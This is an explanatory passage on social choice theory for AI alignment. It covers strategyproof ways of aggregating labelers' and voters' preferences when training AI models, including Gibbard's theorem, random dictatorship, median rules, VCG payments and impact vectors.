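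*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves that strategyproofness is also hard to achieve when the rule produces a ranking. The theorem assumes that each participant wants the final ranking to be as close as possible to her own, measured by the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite order. It covers rules that are anonymous, meaning that they treat all participants alike, and unanimous, meaning that they rank one option above another whenever every participant does. No such rule is strategyproof if there are at least five options and an even number of participants, or four options and a number of participants divisible by four.

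Lederer proved the smallest cases by computer. With five options and two participants, there are 14,400 possible combinations of rankings, and the rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. He wrote the three requirements as a logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a program showed in less than a minute that nothing satisfies it. Adding options that everyone ranks last, or replacing each participant with several copies, extends the result to larger cases. The written-out proof for five options and two participants runs to more than 20 pages, so he also used Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the theorem.

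The restriction to even numbers is partly necessary, because with four options and three or five participants, the computer found rules that meet all three requirements. But with five or more options and any odd number of participants from three up, the impossibility holds if the rule must also rank one option above another whenever all but one participant do. This extra requirement is mild in a large group.

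The best-known rule of this kind, the Kemeny rule, returns the ranking with the smallest total distance from the participants' rankings. It is strategyproof for up to three options, given suitable tie-breaking, but not for four. Lederer gives an example with five voters whose rankings are ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. The rule returns DABC, which contradicts the fourth voter on four of the six pairs. If she reports CBDA instead of BCDA, the rule returns CDAB, which contradicts her true ranking on only three.

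Lederer also shows that strategyproofness conflicts with majority rule. When the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking, returning that ranking seems natural, but with four or more options and enough voters, no strategyproof rule always does so. Theorists already knew that no strategyproof deterministic rule for choosing a single winner always elects the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. According to Lederer, researchers have tried to escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by allowing chance, allowing sets of winners, or restricting people's preferences, but the first two approaches have mostly led to stronger impossibility theorems.

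### The median, and what happens when scales are linked

The median relies on a restriction of this kind, which theorists call single-peaked preferences. The options lie on a line, each person has an ideal point on it, and if two options lie on the same side of that point, she prefers the nearer one. Suppose five people must set a limit on the share of harmless requests that a safety filter may block by mistake, and their ideals are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 20%. The median is 4%. The person who wants 20% would like a higher limit, but her report is already above the median, so raising it changes nothing, and lowering it below 4% would move the limit further from her ideal. The same reasoning works for any fixed position in the order. A group that wanted a stricter limit could agree beforehand to use the second-lowest report, which is 2% here.

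Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for this sort of decision, in which people set the numerical thresholds a system must meet before deployment. They know of no work on choosing the metrics and thresholds together.

Some people's preferences are not single-peaked. Someone might want a strict filter but prefer no filter to a moderate one. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, she likes 10 best, 0 second best and 5 least. If two other people report 0 and 5, her honest report of 10 makes the median 5, her worst outcome. If she reports 0 instead, the median is 0, which she prefers.

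A more common difficulty is that decisions about an AI's behaviour involve several scales at once. Taking the median on each scale separately is still strategyproof if every combination of values is possible and what a person wants on one scale doesn't depend on the others. It may not be strategyproof when the scales are linked, for example when a system can only be more cautious by giving less detail.

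For example, suppose a method takes the median of three labelers' weights on detail and on caution, and picks whichever of two answers scores higher with those medians. Answer A has features $(1,0)$ and answer B has $(\tfrac12,\tfrac34)$. The labelers' true weights are $(5,3)$, $(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$, so both medians are 3. A scores 3 and B scores 3.75, so B wins. Labeler 1 prefers A, which scores 5 under her own weights, while B scores 4.75. If she reports $(5,1)$, the medians become 3 and 1, B's score drops to 2.25, and A wins. The median for caution already matched her true weight, but she gained by lowering it because that changed the winner to the answer with more detail.

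### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues base their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, on medians of weights, and make an assumption that removes such links. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the weight vector that makes a labeler's choices most probable. The method has five steps.

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each labeler's comparisons, which gives one estimated weight vector per labeler.
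2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set containing all the vectors that are reasonably consistent with that labeler's data. With $d$ features, $k$ labelers and $n$ comparisons from each, its radius is about $\sqrt{(d+\log(k/\delta))/n}$, where $\delta$ is a small chance of error.
3. Pick one vector from each confidence set and take the median of each weight. Repeat this for every possible choice of vectors, which gives a set of possible median vectors.
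4. Score each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these median vectors gives it. This is the pessimistic part.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Unlike ordinary RLHF, the first step requires the developer to know who made each comparison.

The main assumption is that the average features a policy can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box in $d$ dimensions, so the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range regardless of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative, so only the signs of the medians matter. With exact data and an odd number of labelers, the method therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature. It avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by splitting one large decision into many decisions with two options each.

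The box assumption also removes the conflict that produced the $1/k$ bound. In that example, each answer had its own feature, and the system could give only one answer. If it could turn up all the features at once, every labeler would get her favourite. Real assistants face trade-offs that the box assumption excludes, since no answer can be both as thorough and as brief as possible.

Under this assumption, the bound on labeler $i$'s gain from misreporting is

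$$\text{gain}\;\le\;c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $c$ is a constant. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound. The number $\kappa_i$ measures how well the comparisons shown to the labeler cover the whole range of possible policies, and it is smaller when the coverage is better. Results in this field usually need good coverage only of the best policy, but a liar might steer the system towards any policy at all. She can't change $\kappa_i$ herself, because it depends on which pairs she sees and not on how she labels them.

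If the method knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain anything by lying. With limited data, it may get the sign of a small weight wrong, so a labeler who slightly likes a feature has a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this does no harm. A labeler who follows a strategy that is best whatever the others do will report the sign of each weight honestly, and exaggerating its size only makes the sign easier to detect. (Wojtowicz and colleagues leave estimation out of their own analysis and assume that people report their preferences directly.)

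The second guarantee concerns welfare. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\kappa_i^*,$$

where $\kappa_i^*$ measures how well labeler $i$'s comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and shrinks as more labelers join. The second comes from estimation error, and grows with the number of labelers. Going from 10 labelers to 100 makes it about ten times larger, and compensating for that takes about 100 times as many comparisons from each labeler. This is an upper limit on the loss, so the method may need less data in practice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments that would show how much.

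The first term also depends on the proof's assumption that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of labelers grows. This happens if the weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but may not if they are skewed. Suppose a feature ranges from −1 to 1, and two-thirds of labelers give it a weight of 0.1 while one-third give it −0.8. The average weight is −0.2, so setting the feature to −1 is best and yields an average reward of 0.2. But the median weight is 0.1, so the method sets the feature to 1 and the average reward is −0.2. The loss of 0.4 remains no matter how many labelers join, which contradicts the bound as Kleine Buening and colleagues state it. The Pell Grant example from the college-application assistant also has a majority that cares a little and a minority that cares a lot.

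### Payments and reputations

Another defence is to charge people for the influence they have. The standard scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. It picks the option with the highest total reported reward, and each participant pays the amount by which her participation lowers the total for everyone else. If $\hat y$ is the chosen option and $r_j(y)$ is the reward that participant $j$ reports for option $y$, participant $i$ pays

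$$p_i=\max_y\sum_{j\ne i}r_j(y)\;-\;\sum_{j\ne i}r_j(\hat y).$$

The first sum is the best the others could have done without her, and she can't affect it. The second is what they get when she takes part. Her true reward minus her payment is therefore the whole group's total reward minus a fixed amount, so she wants the mechanism to maximise that total, which it does if she reports honestly.

In the Pessimistic Social Welfare example, if both labelers are honest, labeler 1 gets a reward of ½ and pays nothing, because labeler 2 would have picked answer $a$ anyway. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike caution, her reward rises to ¾, but she must pay the ½ that labeler 2 loses, which leaves her with ¼.

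Haoran Sun and colleagues and Chanwoo Park and colleagues both proposed payment schemes for language models in 2024. Kleine Buening and colleagues place these schemes in a line of work that often extends VCG to RLHF. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), participants in Sun and colleagues' scheme submit whole reward models, which the developer has to combine even though each participant could gain by manipulating the training rule.

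VCG assumes that people can express how much they care about an AI's behaviour as a sum of money, and that a given sum matters equally to all of them. In a public vote on an AI's constitution, rich people could buy influence at a price they would hardly notice. People can also cheat as a group. If two people both greatly exaggerate how much they like an option, it may still win when either one's report is removed, in which case neither pays anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and their method avoids them. Payments are easier to imagine between companies, and a 2024 scheme by Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken was meant for online advertising.

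The same survey describes older payment schemes, known as peer prediction, which reward honest reports of subjective judgements that nobody can check. Output-agreement methods, for example, pay people when their answers match. This may encourage a bored annotator to concentrate, but it does little to stop misreporting by one who cares more about the model than about the fee. It could also teach people with unusual values to imitate the majority.

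Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed a method in 2024 that uses influence instead of money as the incentive for honesty. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, labelers give feedback one after another, and the system takes a weighted average of their reports. It tries to identify the most accurate labeler and adjusts the weights so that labelers do better by reporting honestly. Lying now can therefore reduce a labeler's influence later, although this shouldn't deter someone who is about to leave.

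The method also assumes that labelers can be more or less accurate, which makes sense for questions like whether a piece of code runs. When people disagree about values, there may be no correct answer to judge them against, and the system could end up giving the most weight to whoever shares the outlook built into its measure of accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues also object that the labelers in Hao and Duan's model try to influence the estimated rewards, whereas real ones presumably care about what the finished system does.

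### Whether people know enough to manipulate

A common reply to these results is that real participants know too little to misreport successfully. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows only that someone could gain by lying under some combination of preferences, not that such cases are common or easy to recognise. To find a lie that helps, a participant usually needs to know roughly what others will report and how the rule will combine the reports.

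Conitzer and colleagues accept that ignorance of either may weaken the incentive to lie, but note that designers often can't guarantee such ignorance. They compare relying on it to security through obscurity, the practice of protecting a computer system by hiding how it works. An and Du similarly treat annotators who understand the aggregation rule as strategic.

Keeping voters ignorant is especially hard when the vote shapes a public AI system, because anyone can question the current model to see which views won last time and decide what to exaggerate in the next round. Hiding the rule would make a public process harder to trust. Huang and colleagues, for example, published how they scored statements for their collective constitution. This helps outsiders check the result, but it would also help participants in a second round work out which statements were close to the cut-off.

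A participant who could find a way to gain by lying might not bother if the gain were small. Lederer tests this idea for rules that return rankings, using the incentive ratio, which is the largest factor by which a participant can increase her utility by lying. Her utility is the number of pairs of options on which the final ranking agrees with hers. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and the ratio for the Kemeny rule is between 35 and 45. The best rule he studied, which orders options by the worst rank that anyone gives them, has a ratio of 8. These are worst cases and may be rare, but the results do not guarantee that the gains are small.

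The ratio is infinite for rules that give points by rank, including the Borda count, which reward models approximate, because a voter may be able to gain by lying when her honest report leads to a ranking that reverses her preference on every pair. She doesn't need to know much about the other voters, since no lie can leave her with a worse ranking than the one she expects from reporting honestly.

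People who have only a rough idea of how others will vote may still misreport, but do it badly. In the earlier Borda example, an option that everybody ranked third tied for first place.

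## Random dictatorship, and why chance can make honesty the best policy

Under some randomised rules, a participant can find her best report without knowing anything about how the others will vote. The simplest is random dictatorship, or random ballot. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, pictured it as drawing one ballot from a hat. If $n$ people vote and $n_x$ of them rank option $x$ first, then $x$ wins with probability $n_x/n$.

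### Why lying doesn't help

Take any participant, and suppose the others have voted in any way at all. With probability $(n-1)/n$, somebody else's ballot comes out of the hat and hers makes no difference. With probability $1/n$, hers comes out and decides the matter alone. She controls only what happens in the second case, so she should name the option she likes best. If her favourite is $x$ and she names $y$ instead, her expected utility changes by

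$$\frac{u(y)-u(x)}{n},$$

which is negative. The other votes don't appear in this formula, so honesty is a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever anyone else does. The rest of her ranking has no effect, so she has no reason to lie about that either.

Suppose 100 people choose between three draft policies for a chatbot. Forty rank them A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, B, A. If the policy with the most first choices won, A would win, and C's supporters could stop it by voting for B. Under random dictatorship, the policies have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. If one of C's supporters names B instead, the chances become 40%, 36% and 24%. Say she values C at 1, B at 0.8 and A at 0. Her expected utility falls from 0.53 to 0.528, and if all 25 tell the same lie, it falls to 0.48. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025)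 shows more generally that under a strategyproof rule, people who share the same preferences can't gain by lying together.

People with different preferences can sometimes gain by coordinating their votes. Suppose A's supporters and C's supporters both value B, their second choice, at 0.8 and their third choice at 0. Everyone would be better off if all 100 voters named B. The expected utility of A's supporters would rise from 0.68 to 0.8, and that of C's supporters from 0.53 to 0.8. But each supporter of A or C could do slightly better by breaking the agreement, so it would be hard to keep.

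Each ballot controls exactly $1/n$ of the winning probability, however close the race is. In a majority vote, a ballot matters only if it makes or breaks a tie. *Should We Vote in Non-Deterministic Elections?* (Jacobs and Heitzig, 2024) describes the same property for groups. Under random ballot, a group with X% of the votes controls X% of the winning probability, whereas 51% gives it complete control under majority rule.

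They also mention a rule that lies between the two, which draws ballots until two name the same option. In the example, if each drawn ballot is put back, this rule gives A 43.6%, B 35.5% and C 20.9%. It favours large groups a little, and that is enough to reward lying. If C's supporters all name B, A's chance drops to 35.2% and B's rises to 64.8%, which raises the expected utility of C's supporters from 0.49 to 0.52.

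### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings without ties into a lottery is a probability mixture of two kinds of simple rule. A *unilateral* rule responds to only one particular person's ballot. A *duple* rule only ever picks one of two fixed options. In effect, a strategyproof rule draws one of these simple rules at random, with chances that don't depend on the votes, and then applies it. So no strategyproof rule can use chance more sparingly, for example by holding a vote first and drawing lots only among the best options.

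The theorem holds because a strategyproof rule can respond to changes in a ballot in only a few ways. If a participant swaps the options in third and fourth place, her top two stay the same, so their combined probability must too. Otherwise, one of the two ballots would give the top two a better chance, and a person who cared almost only about getting either of them would submit that ballot even if it misreported her third and fourth choices. The same argument applies to her first choice, her top four and so on. The swap can therefore only move probability between the two options that changed places, and it can't take any from the one that moved up. Gibbard proved that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it responds this way to every swap of adjacent options.

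When there are at least three options, a mild further requirement called unanimity eliminates most of the family. It says that an option everyone ranks first must win for certain. A duple rule can only pick one of two fixed options, so it fails when everyone ranks a third option first. A unilateral rule must always pick its one voter's favourite, because otherwise it could pick something else even when everyone submitted the same ballot. This leaves only dictatorships in the mixture. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each voter needs the same chance of being the dictator, and the result is random dictatorship.

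Requiring *ex post* efficiency, which forbids picking an option if everyone prefers some other one, has the same effect, since it implies unanimity. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) reports that unanimity and strategyproofness also force a rule to be a random dictatorship when it can assign probability to sets of tied options.

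A stricter requirement is that a voting rule must never choose a lottery when everyone would prefer another one, given how much they value each option. Gibbard showed that only a fixed dictatorship is strategyproof and meets this requirement. Random dictatorship fails it in the example with 100 people, because they would all have preferred B for certain.

Theorists disagree about whether these results are good news. Gibbard called his own examples unattractive and thought any mixture of unilateral and duple rules was "grossly defective" for making community decisions. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) consider the theorem much more positive than its deterministic counterpart, because random dictatorship gives everyone equal power while a fixed dictatorship gives it all to one person. They also point out that random dictatorship randomises over all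 the options in almost all elections.

### The rest of the family

Many other strategyproof rules are available if unanimity is not required. In 1979, Salvador Barberà described all the strategyproof rules that treat voters alike and options alike. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) restates his theorem. Every such rule is a mixture of two types. The first type draws a ballot at random, then picks a place on it with fixed probabilities that never increase further down the ranking. Random dictatorship always picks first place, while the previous section's coin flip between a labeler's top two choices picks first or second. The second type draws two options at random and chooses between them with probabilities that depend only on how many people prefer each.

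Gibbard's example of the second type draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A voter can't gain by lying, because only two options remain once the pair is drawn. Theorists call this the randomised Copeland rule, since an option's chance is proportional to the number of majority votes it would win. The randomised Borda rule belongs to both types. It draws two options and one ballot at random and picks the option that ballot ranks higher, so each option's chance is proportional to its Borda count. Unlike the ordinary Borda count, it is strategyproof.

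The table shows the results of these rules for the same 100 people. The last column gives the chance that, if they all submitted the same ranking, their shared favourite would win.

| Rule | A | B | C | Shared favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 35% | 25% | 100% |
| Randomised Borda | 26.7% | 45% | 28.3% | 66.7% |
| Randomised Copeland | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 60 votes to 40 and C by 75 to 25. Both of the other rules give B a better chance than random dictatorship does, but they can also choose something that nobody wants. Suppose everyone ranks five candidate answers in the same order and considers the last two dangerous. The randomised Copeland rule draws one of ten possible pairs, and one of those pairs consists of the two dangerous answers, so the rule picks a dangerous answer 10% of the time. It picks the best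 answer only 40% of the time.

Brandt and colleagues show that more careful design can't do much about this. With $m$ options, no strategyproof rule can guarantee the Condorcet winner a probability above $2/m$, or 20% with ten options. The randomised Copeland rule achieves this bound. They also prove that a strategyproof rule can avoid bad options only by becoming more like random dictatorship. If a strategyproof rule never gives a probability above $(1-\varepsilon)/m$ to an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, it must be a mixture in which a random dictatorship has a weight of at least $\varepsilon$. If a developer with ten options wants to limit the chance of any such option to 1%, at least 90% of the rule must be random dictatorship.

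The best choice within the family depends on the designer's goal. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) finds that mixtures of dictatorships are the best strategyproof rules for choosing an option that many people rank first, and that majority votes between two randomly chosen options are best for avoiding an option that many people rank last.

### What counts as a gain

A lie that replaced the cautious answer with an even chance of a full answer or a refusal would help Ben and harm Ana, even though they ranked the three answers to the medical question in the same order. Whether a rule is strategyproof can therefore depend on which voter's gain counts.

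Gibbard used the strictest standard. A rule fails it if a lie could benefit anyone whose utilities fit her true ranking, however unusual those utilities are. There is an equivalent definition that doesn't mention utilities. If $p$ is the lottery that follows from an honest report and $q$ is one that follows from a lie, then for every option $x$,

$$\sum_{y\,\succcurlyeq\, x}p(y)\;\ge\;\sum_{y\,\succcurlyeq\, x}q(y),$$

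where the sums run over $x$ and all the options the participant prefers to it. Honesty must give her at least as good a chance of her first choice, at least as good a chance of one of her top two, and so on. Economists call this stochastic dominance.

Often neither of two lotteries dominates the other, as with the cautious answer and the gamble. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) studies a more lenient standard, under which a lie counts as a manipulation only if it produces a lottery that is better for every utility function that fits the ranking. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) study a standard that prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better result. They note that it can lead to odd comparisons. Under this standard, someone who ranks the options a, b, c, d is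 indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or d. She is also indifferent between that gamble and an even chance of b or c. But she prefers b for certain to an even chance of b or c.

Random dictatorship passes all of these tests, because a lie can only move probability away from the participant's favourite. For other rules, the result can depend on which test is used. Lederer gives an example with three voters, whose rankings are abc, bca and cab, and a rule that gives each option a one-third chance. If the first voter reports bac instead, b wins for certain. With utilities of 3, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, her expected utility falls from 4/3 to 1, so she wouldn't lie. With utilities of 3, 2 and 0, it rises from 5/3 to 2, so she gains by lying.

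Lederer therefore proposes requiring strategyproofness only for utilities that people are likely to have. This allows a modified random dictatorship in which an option wins outright if nearly everyone ranks it first. Such a rule can't be strategyproof by Gibbard's standard, even if "nearly everyone" means all but one. Suppose 100 people vote and an option needs 95 first choices to win outright. Ninety-four people rank X first, five rank Z first, and the last voter prefers Y, then X, then Z. If she is honest, X has a 94% chance of winning, Z has 5% and Y has 1%. If she names X, it wins for certain. When Y is worth 1 to her and Z is worth 0, she does better by lying if X is worth more than one-sixth. The modified rule therefore meets the relaxed standard only if people care far more about their favourite than about anything else, which seems unlikely when the options are similar drafts of a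 policy.

### Reporting how much one cares

Ratings contain more information than rankings, so a rule might be able to use them to find compromises without rewarding lies. For example, suppose two people rate three answers from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If they have the same favourite, it wins. If their favourites differ and both rate the remaining answer at 0.5 or more, that answer wins as a compromise. Otherwise, a coin flip decides between their favourites.

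Ana rates the full answer at 1, the cautious one at 0.7 and a refusal at 0. Cara rates the cautious answer at 1, the full one at 0.6 and a refusal at 0. Neither wants a refusal, so if both report honestly, a coin flip decides between the full and cautious answers, which is worth 0.8 to Cara. But she can pretend that a refusal is her favourite and rate the cautious answer at 0.9. The cautious answer then looks like a compromise between a full answer and a refusal, so it wins for certain and Cara gets her real favourite.

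Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that every attempt of this kind fails. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. If there are at least three options and everyone has a single favourite, any unanimous and strategyproof rule must be a random dictatorship, even if it may use the full ratings. The ratings can therefore affect the result only by showing which option each person likes best.

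The proof relies on people who barely prefer their favourite to their second choice. Dutta and colleagues show that if any nonzero difference in utility must have some minimum size, other rules can also be unanimous and strategyproof, but these rules approach random dictatorship as the minimum shrinks. A rating scale with eleven points doesn't guarantee such a minimum, because people's actual preferences may be finer than the scale. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, similarly show, without assuming unanimity, that any strategyproof rule satisfying a continuity condition (roughly, that slightly different ratings don't lead to very different results) can use only the order in which voters rank the options.

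Hylland's theorem still depends on unanimity, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has found an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility. They do give a general test. A rule is strategyproof if and only if it works as though each participant chose her favourite item from a menu that depends only on the others' reports. Under random dictatorship, each participant's menu lets her put $1/n$ of the probability on any option she likes.

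### When raters are indifferent

So far we have assumed that every voter has a single favourite, but real feedback is full of ties. A rater may give several answers a 6, and a participant who votes "agree" on fifty statements for a constitution hasn't indicated which she likes best. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that no one is indifferent between options, and Gibbard's ballots didn't allow ties.

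Gibbard noted that his theorem fails if voters may report ties. His counterexample is a serial dictatorship, in which a fixed dictator's favourite wins and, if she has several, a "prime henchman" chooses among them. Nobody gains by lying, but the rule isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple rules because the henchman's ballot sometimes matters. Gibbard didn't think this made much difference, since any strategyproof rule must still behave like such a mixture whenever nobody is indifferent.

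The fair version is *random serial dictatorship*, which puts the participants in a random order. The first person narrows the options to her favourites, the second narrows those to the ones she likes best, and so on, with a random draw at the end if several are left. Each person only chooses among the options still available at her turn, so she has no reason to lie. If everyone has a single favourite, the first person chooses the outcome and the rule is the same as random dictatorship.

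Ties create a new problem, though. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) illustrates it with four voters. Braces mark options that a voter likes equally.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a, c}, b, d |
| 2 | {b, d}, a, c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

If voter 3 comes first, a wins, and if voter 4 comes first, b wins. If voter 1 comes first, a and c remain, and the next voter picks a, unless it is voter 4, who picks c. If voter 2 comes first, the next voter picks b, unless it is voter 3, who picks d. Altogether, a and b each win with probability 5/12, while c and d each win with probability 1/12.

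All four voters would prefer an even chance of a or b. This lottery moves 1/12 of the probability from c to a and another 1/12 from d to b. Voter 4 loses from the first change, because she prefers c to a, but gains more from the second, which replaces her worst option with her best. Voter 3 is in the same position with the two changes reversed. Voters 1 and 2 are each indifferent to one change and gain from the other. These preferences hold for any utilities that fit the rankings. When everybody has a single favourite, random dictatorship never produces a lottery that all voters would swap for another regardless of their exact utilities. Any other lottery would take probability away from somebody's favourite, and that person might value it so far above the other options that the change would leave them worse off.

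Forbidding ties would make the outcome in this example worse. If voters 1 and 2 broke their ties by flipping a coin, random dictatorship would give a and b 3/8 each, and c and d 1/8 each. The chance of c or d would rise from 1/6 to 1/4, and all four voters would still prefer an even chance of a or b.

No other fair rule solves the problem completely. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) shows that, with at least four voters and four options, no rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and accepts ties in rankings is both strategyproof and efficient. This holds even under lenient definitions of both terms. A lie counts against strategyproofness only if it benefits the voter for every utility function that fits her ranking, and a lottery counts as inefficient only if, for all such utilities, another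 lottery is better for someone and worse for nobody.

They proved this by computer. They used a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, and it found 94 conditions on 47 preference profiles that cannot. They then turned the result into a formal proof and verified it with Isabelle, the program that later checked Lederer's theorem about rankings. The proof extends to larger cases if we add voters who are indifferent between all the options, and options that the original voters all rank last.

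A designer who allows ties must therefore give up efficiency, equal treatment of voters, or strategyproofness. Random serial dictatorship gives up efficiency, and a serial dictatorship with a fixed order gives up equal treatment. Maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin, keep both but are not strategyproof. In the four-voter example, random serial dictatorship causes only a modest loss of efficiency, because it misplaces just a sixth of the probability.

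## Random dictatorship inside a trained model

A random ballot usually settles one decision, but an AI model answers millions of questions. If a developer drew one participant at random and trained the model on her preferences alone, everyone else would have no influence until the next version. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a developer can instead train a single model whose sampled answers give every participant the same expected welfare as the lottery. They also prove that ordinary RLHF already comes close to doing this, which seems to contradict the finding that RLHF acts like a Borda count and rewards lying.

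### The impact vector

In this framework, a query is a prompt with two candidate answers, and the model must choose one. As in the Moral Machine proposal, each answer has a vector of features and each participant has a vector of weights. For query $z$, write $\alpha_z$ for the features of the first answer minus those of the second. Participant $n$, whose weights are $\theta_n$, prefers the first answer by $\theta_n\cdot\alpha_z$, where a negative number means she prefers the second. The model has its own weights $\theta$ and picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot\alpha_z)$, the Bradley–Terry formula.

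A participant's welfare is how much better off she is than if the model flipped a coin every time, averaged over the queries that users will ask:

$$U_n(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\theta_n\cdot\alpha_z)\big(\sigma(\theta\cdot\alpha_z)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The first factor is how much she prefers the first answer, and the second is how far the model's chance of picking it exceeds one half. Her weights are the same for every query, so they can come out of the average:

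$$U_n(\theta)=\theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta),\qquad \psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\theta\cdot\alpha_z)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Wojtowicz and colleagues call $\psi(\theta)$ the model's impact vector. It lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than coin flips would. The vector is the same for all participants, but they may value its features differently.

Welfare is therefore linear in the impact vector. If a lottery deploys one of two models with equal probability, each participant's expected welfare equals her welfare at the average of their impact vectors. Averaging the two models' weights would generally give a different result, because $\sigma$ is nonlinear.

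The impacts that models can achieve form a convex set, so any average of achievable impacts is also achievable, at least as a limit. Each impact inside the set comes from exactly one model, ignoring differences in weights that don't affect how the model answers any query. Models on the edge of the set answer some queries with certainty, which would take infinitely large weights.

### Menus and votes on each query

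The general test for strategyproofness also applies here, with impact vectors as the items on each participant's menu. A participant has no reason to lie if the others' reports fix her menu and the rule always gives her the best item on it. Conversely, under any strategyproof rule, her honest report must lead to the best of all the impacts she could bring about by changing her report. Averaging fails this test in the three-rater example from the first section. When the other two raters give an answer 6, the first rater has a menu of scores from 4 to about 7.3. She would like 4, the closest to her honest 3, but reporting 3 gives her 5.

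The menu test isn't a method for building a rule, so Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of rules that pass it, which they call voting by issues. For each query, the rule uses only participants' preferred answers to set the probability of each answer. An extra vote for an answer must never lower its probability, and an answer that everyone prefers must be certain. The rule can differ between queries, so a developer could use majority vote for questions of tone and require 90% support before the model gives an answer that might help someone do harm.

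Every rule in this family is strategyproof because a participant's welfare is a sum over queries, each of her votes affects only its own query, and an honest vote can only help the answer she prefers. Exaggerating does not help her because the rule does not use the strength of her preferences.

Majority vote on every query can be strategyproof without contradicting Gibbard's theorem, even though it is neither a dictatorship nor a lottery over dictatorships. The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. Here an option is a complete pattern of answers to all the queries, and linear utilities rule out many rankings of such patterns. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that this leaves room for more strategyproof rules. For example, nobody can want the model to joke about either both political parties or neither, because their preference on one query would then depend on the model's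 answer to another.

Random dictatorship is the rule in this family that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. The developer can draw one participant and deploy her ideal model permanently, or draw a new participant for every query and follow her choice. Expected welfare is the same either way, but the risk differs. A single draw leaves the losers with a model they dislike for as long as it runs, while repeated draws spread the wins and losses over many queries. The developer may give some participants a higher chance of being drawn, provided it sets these chances before seeing any reports. Honest reporting is then best even for participants who don't know their own chance.

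### One model instead of a lottery

An example with two people and two queries shows how a developer can replace the lottery with one model. Half the time, users ask a medical question, which the model can answer in full or with heavy cautions. The other half, they ask for a political joke, which it can write or decline. The first feature is medical detail and the second is irreverence, so the two queries have $\alpha_1=(1,0)$ and $\alpha_2=(0,1)$. Maya badly wants full answers and mildly dislikes the jokes, so her weights are $(4,-1)$. Tom's are $(-1,4)$. Suppose the lottery picks Maya with probability 75%.

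| Model | Full medical answer | Joke | Maya's welfare | Tom's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's ideal | 100% | 0% | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Tom's ideal | 0% | 100% | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| The draw | 75% | 25% | 0.625 | −0.625 |
| Always a full answer, always a joke | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Maya's ideal model has impact $(\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$ and Tom's has $(-\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, so the draw has an average impact of $(\tfrac18,-\tfrac18)$. To match this average with one model, the developer needs weights that give a full answer 75% of the time and a joke 25% of the time. These weights are $(\ln 3,-\ln 3)$, or about $(1.10,-1.10)$, because $\sigma(\ln 3)=\tfrac34$. The model has fixed weights and needs no record of who holds which view, and its sampled answers give Maya and Tom exactly the welfare they expect from the draw.

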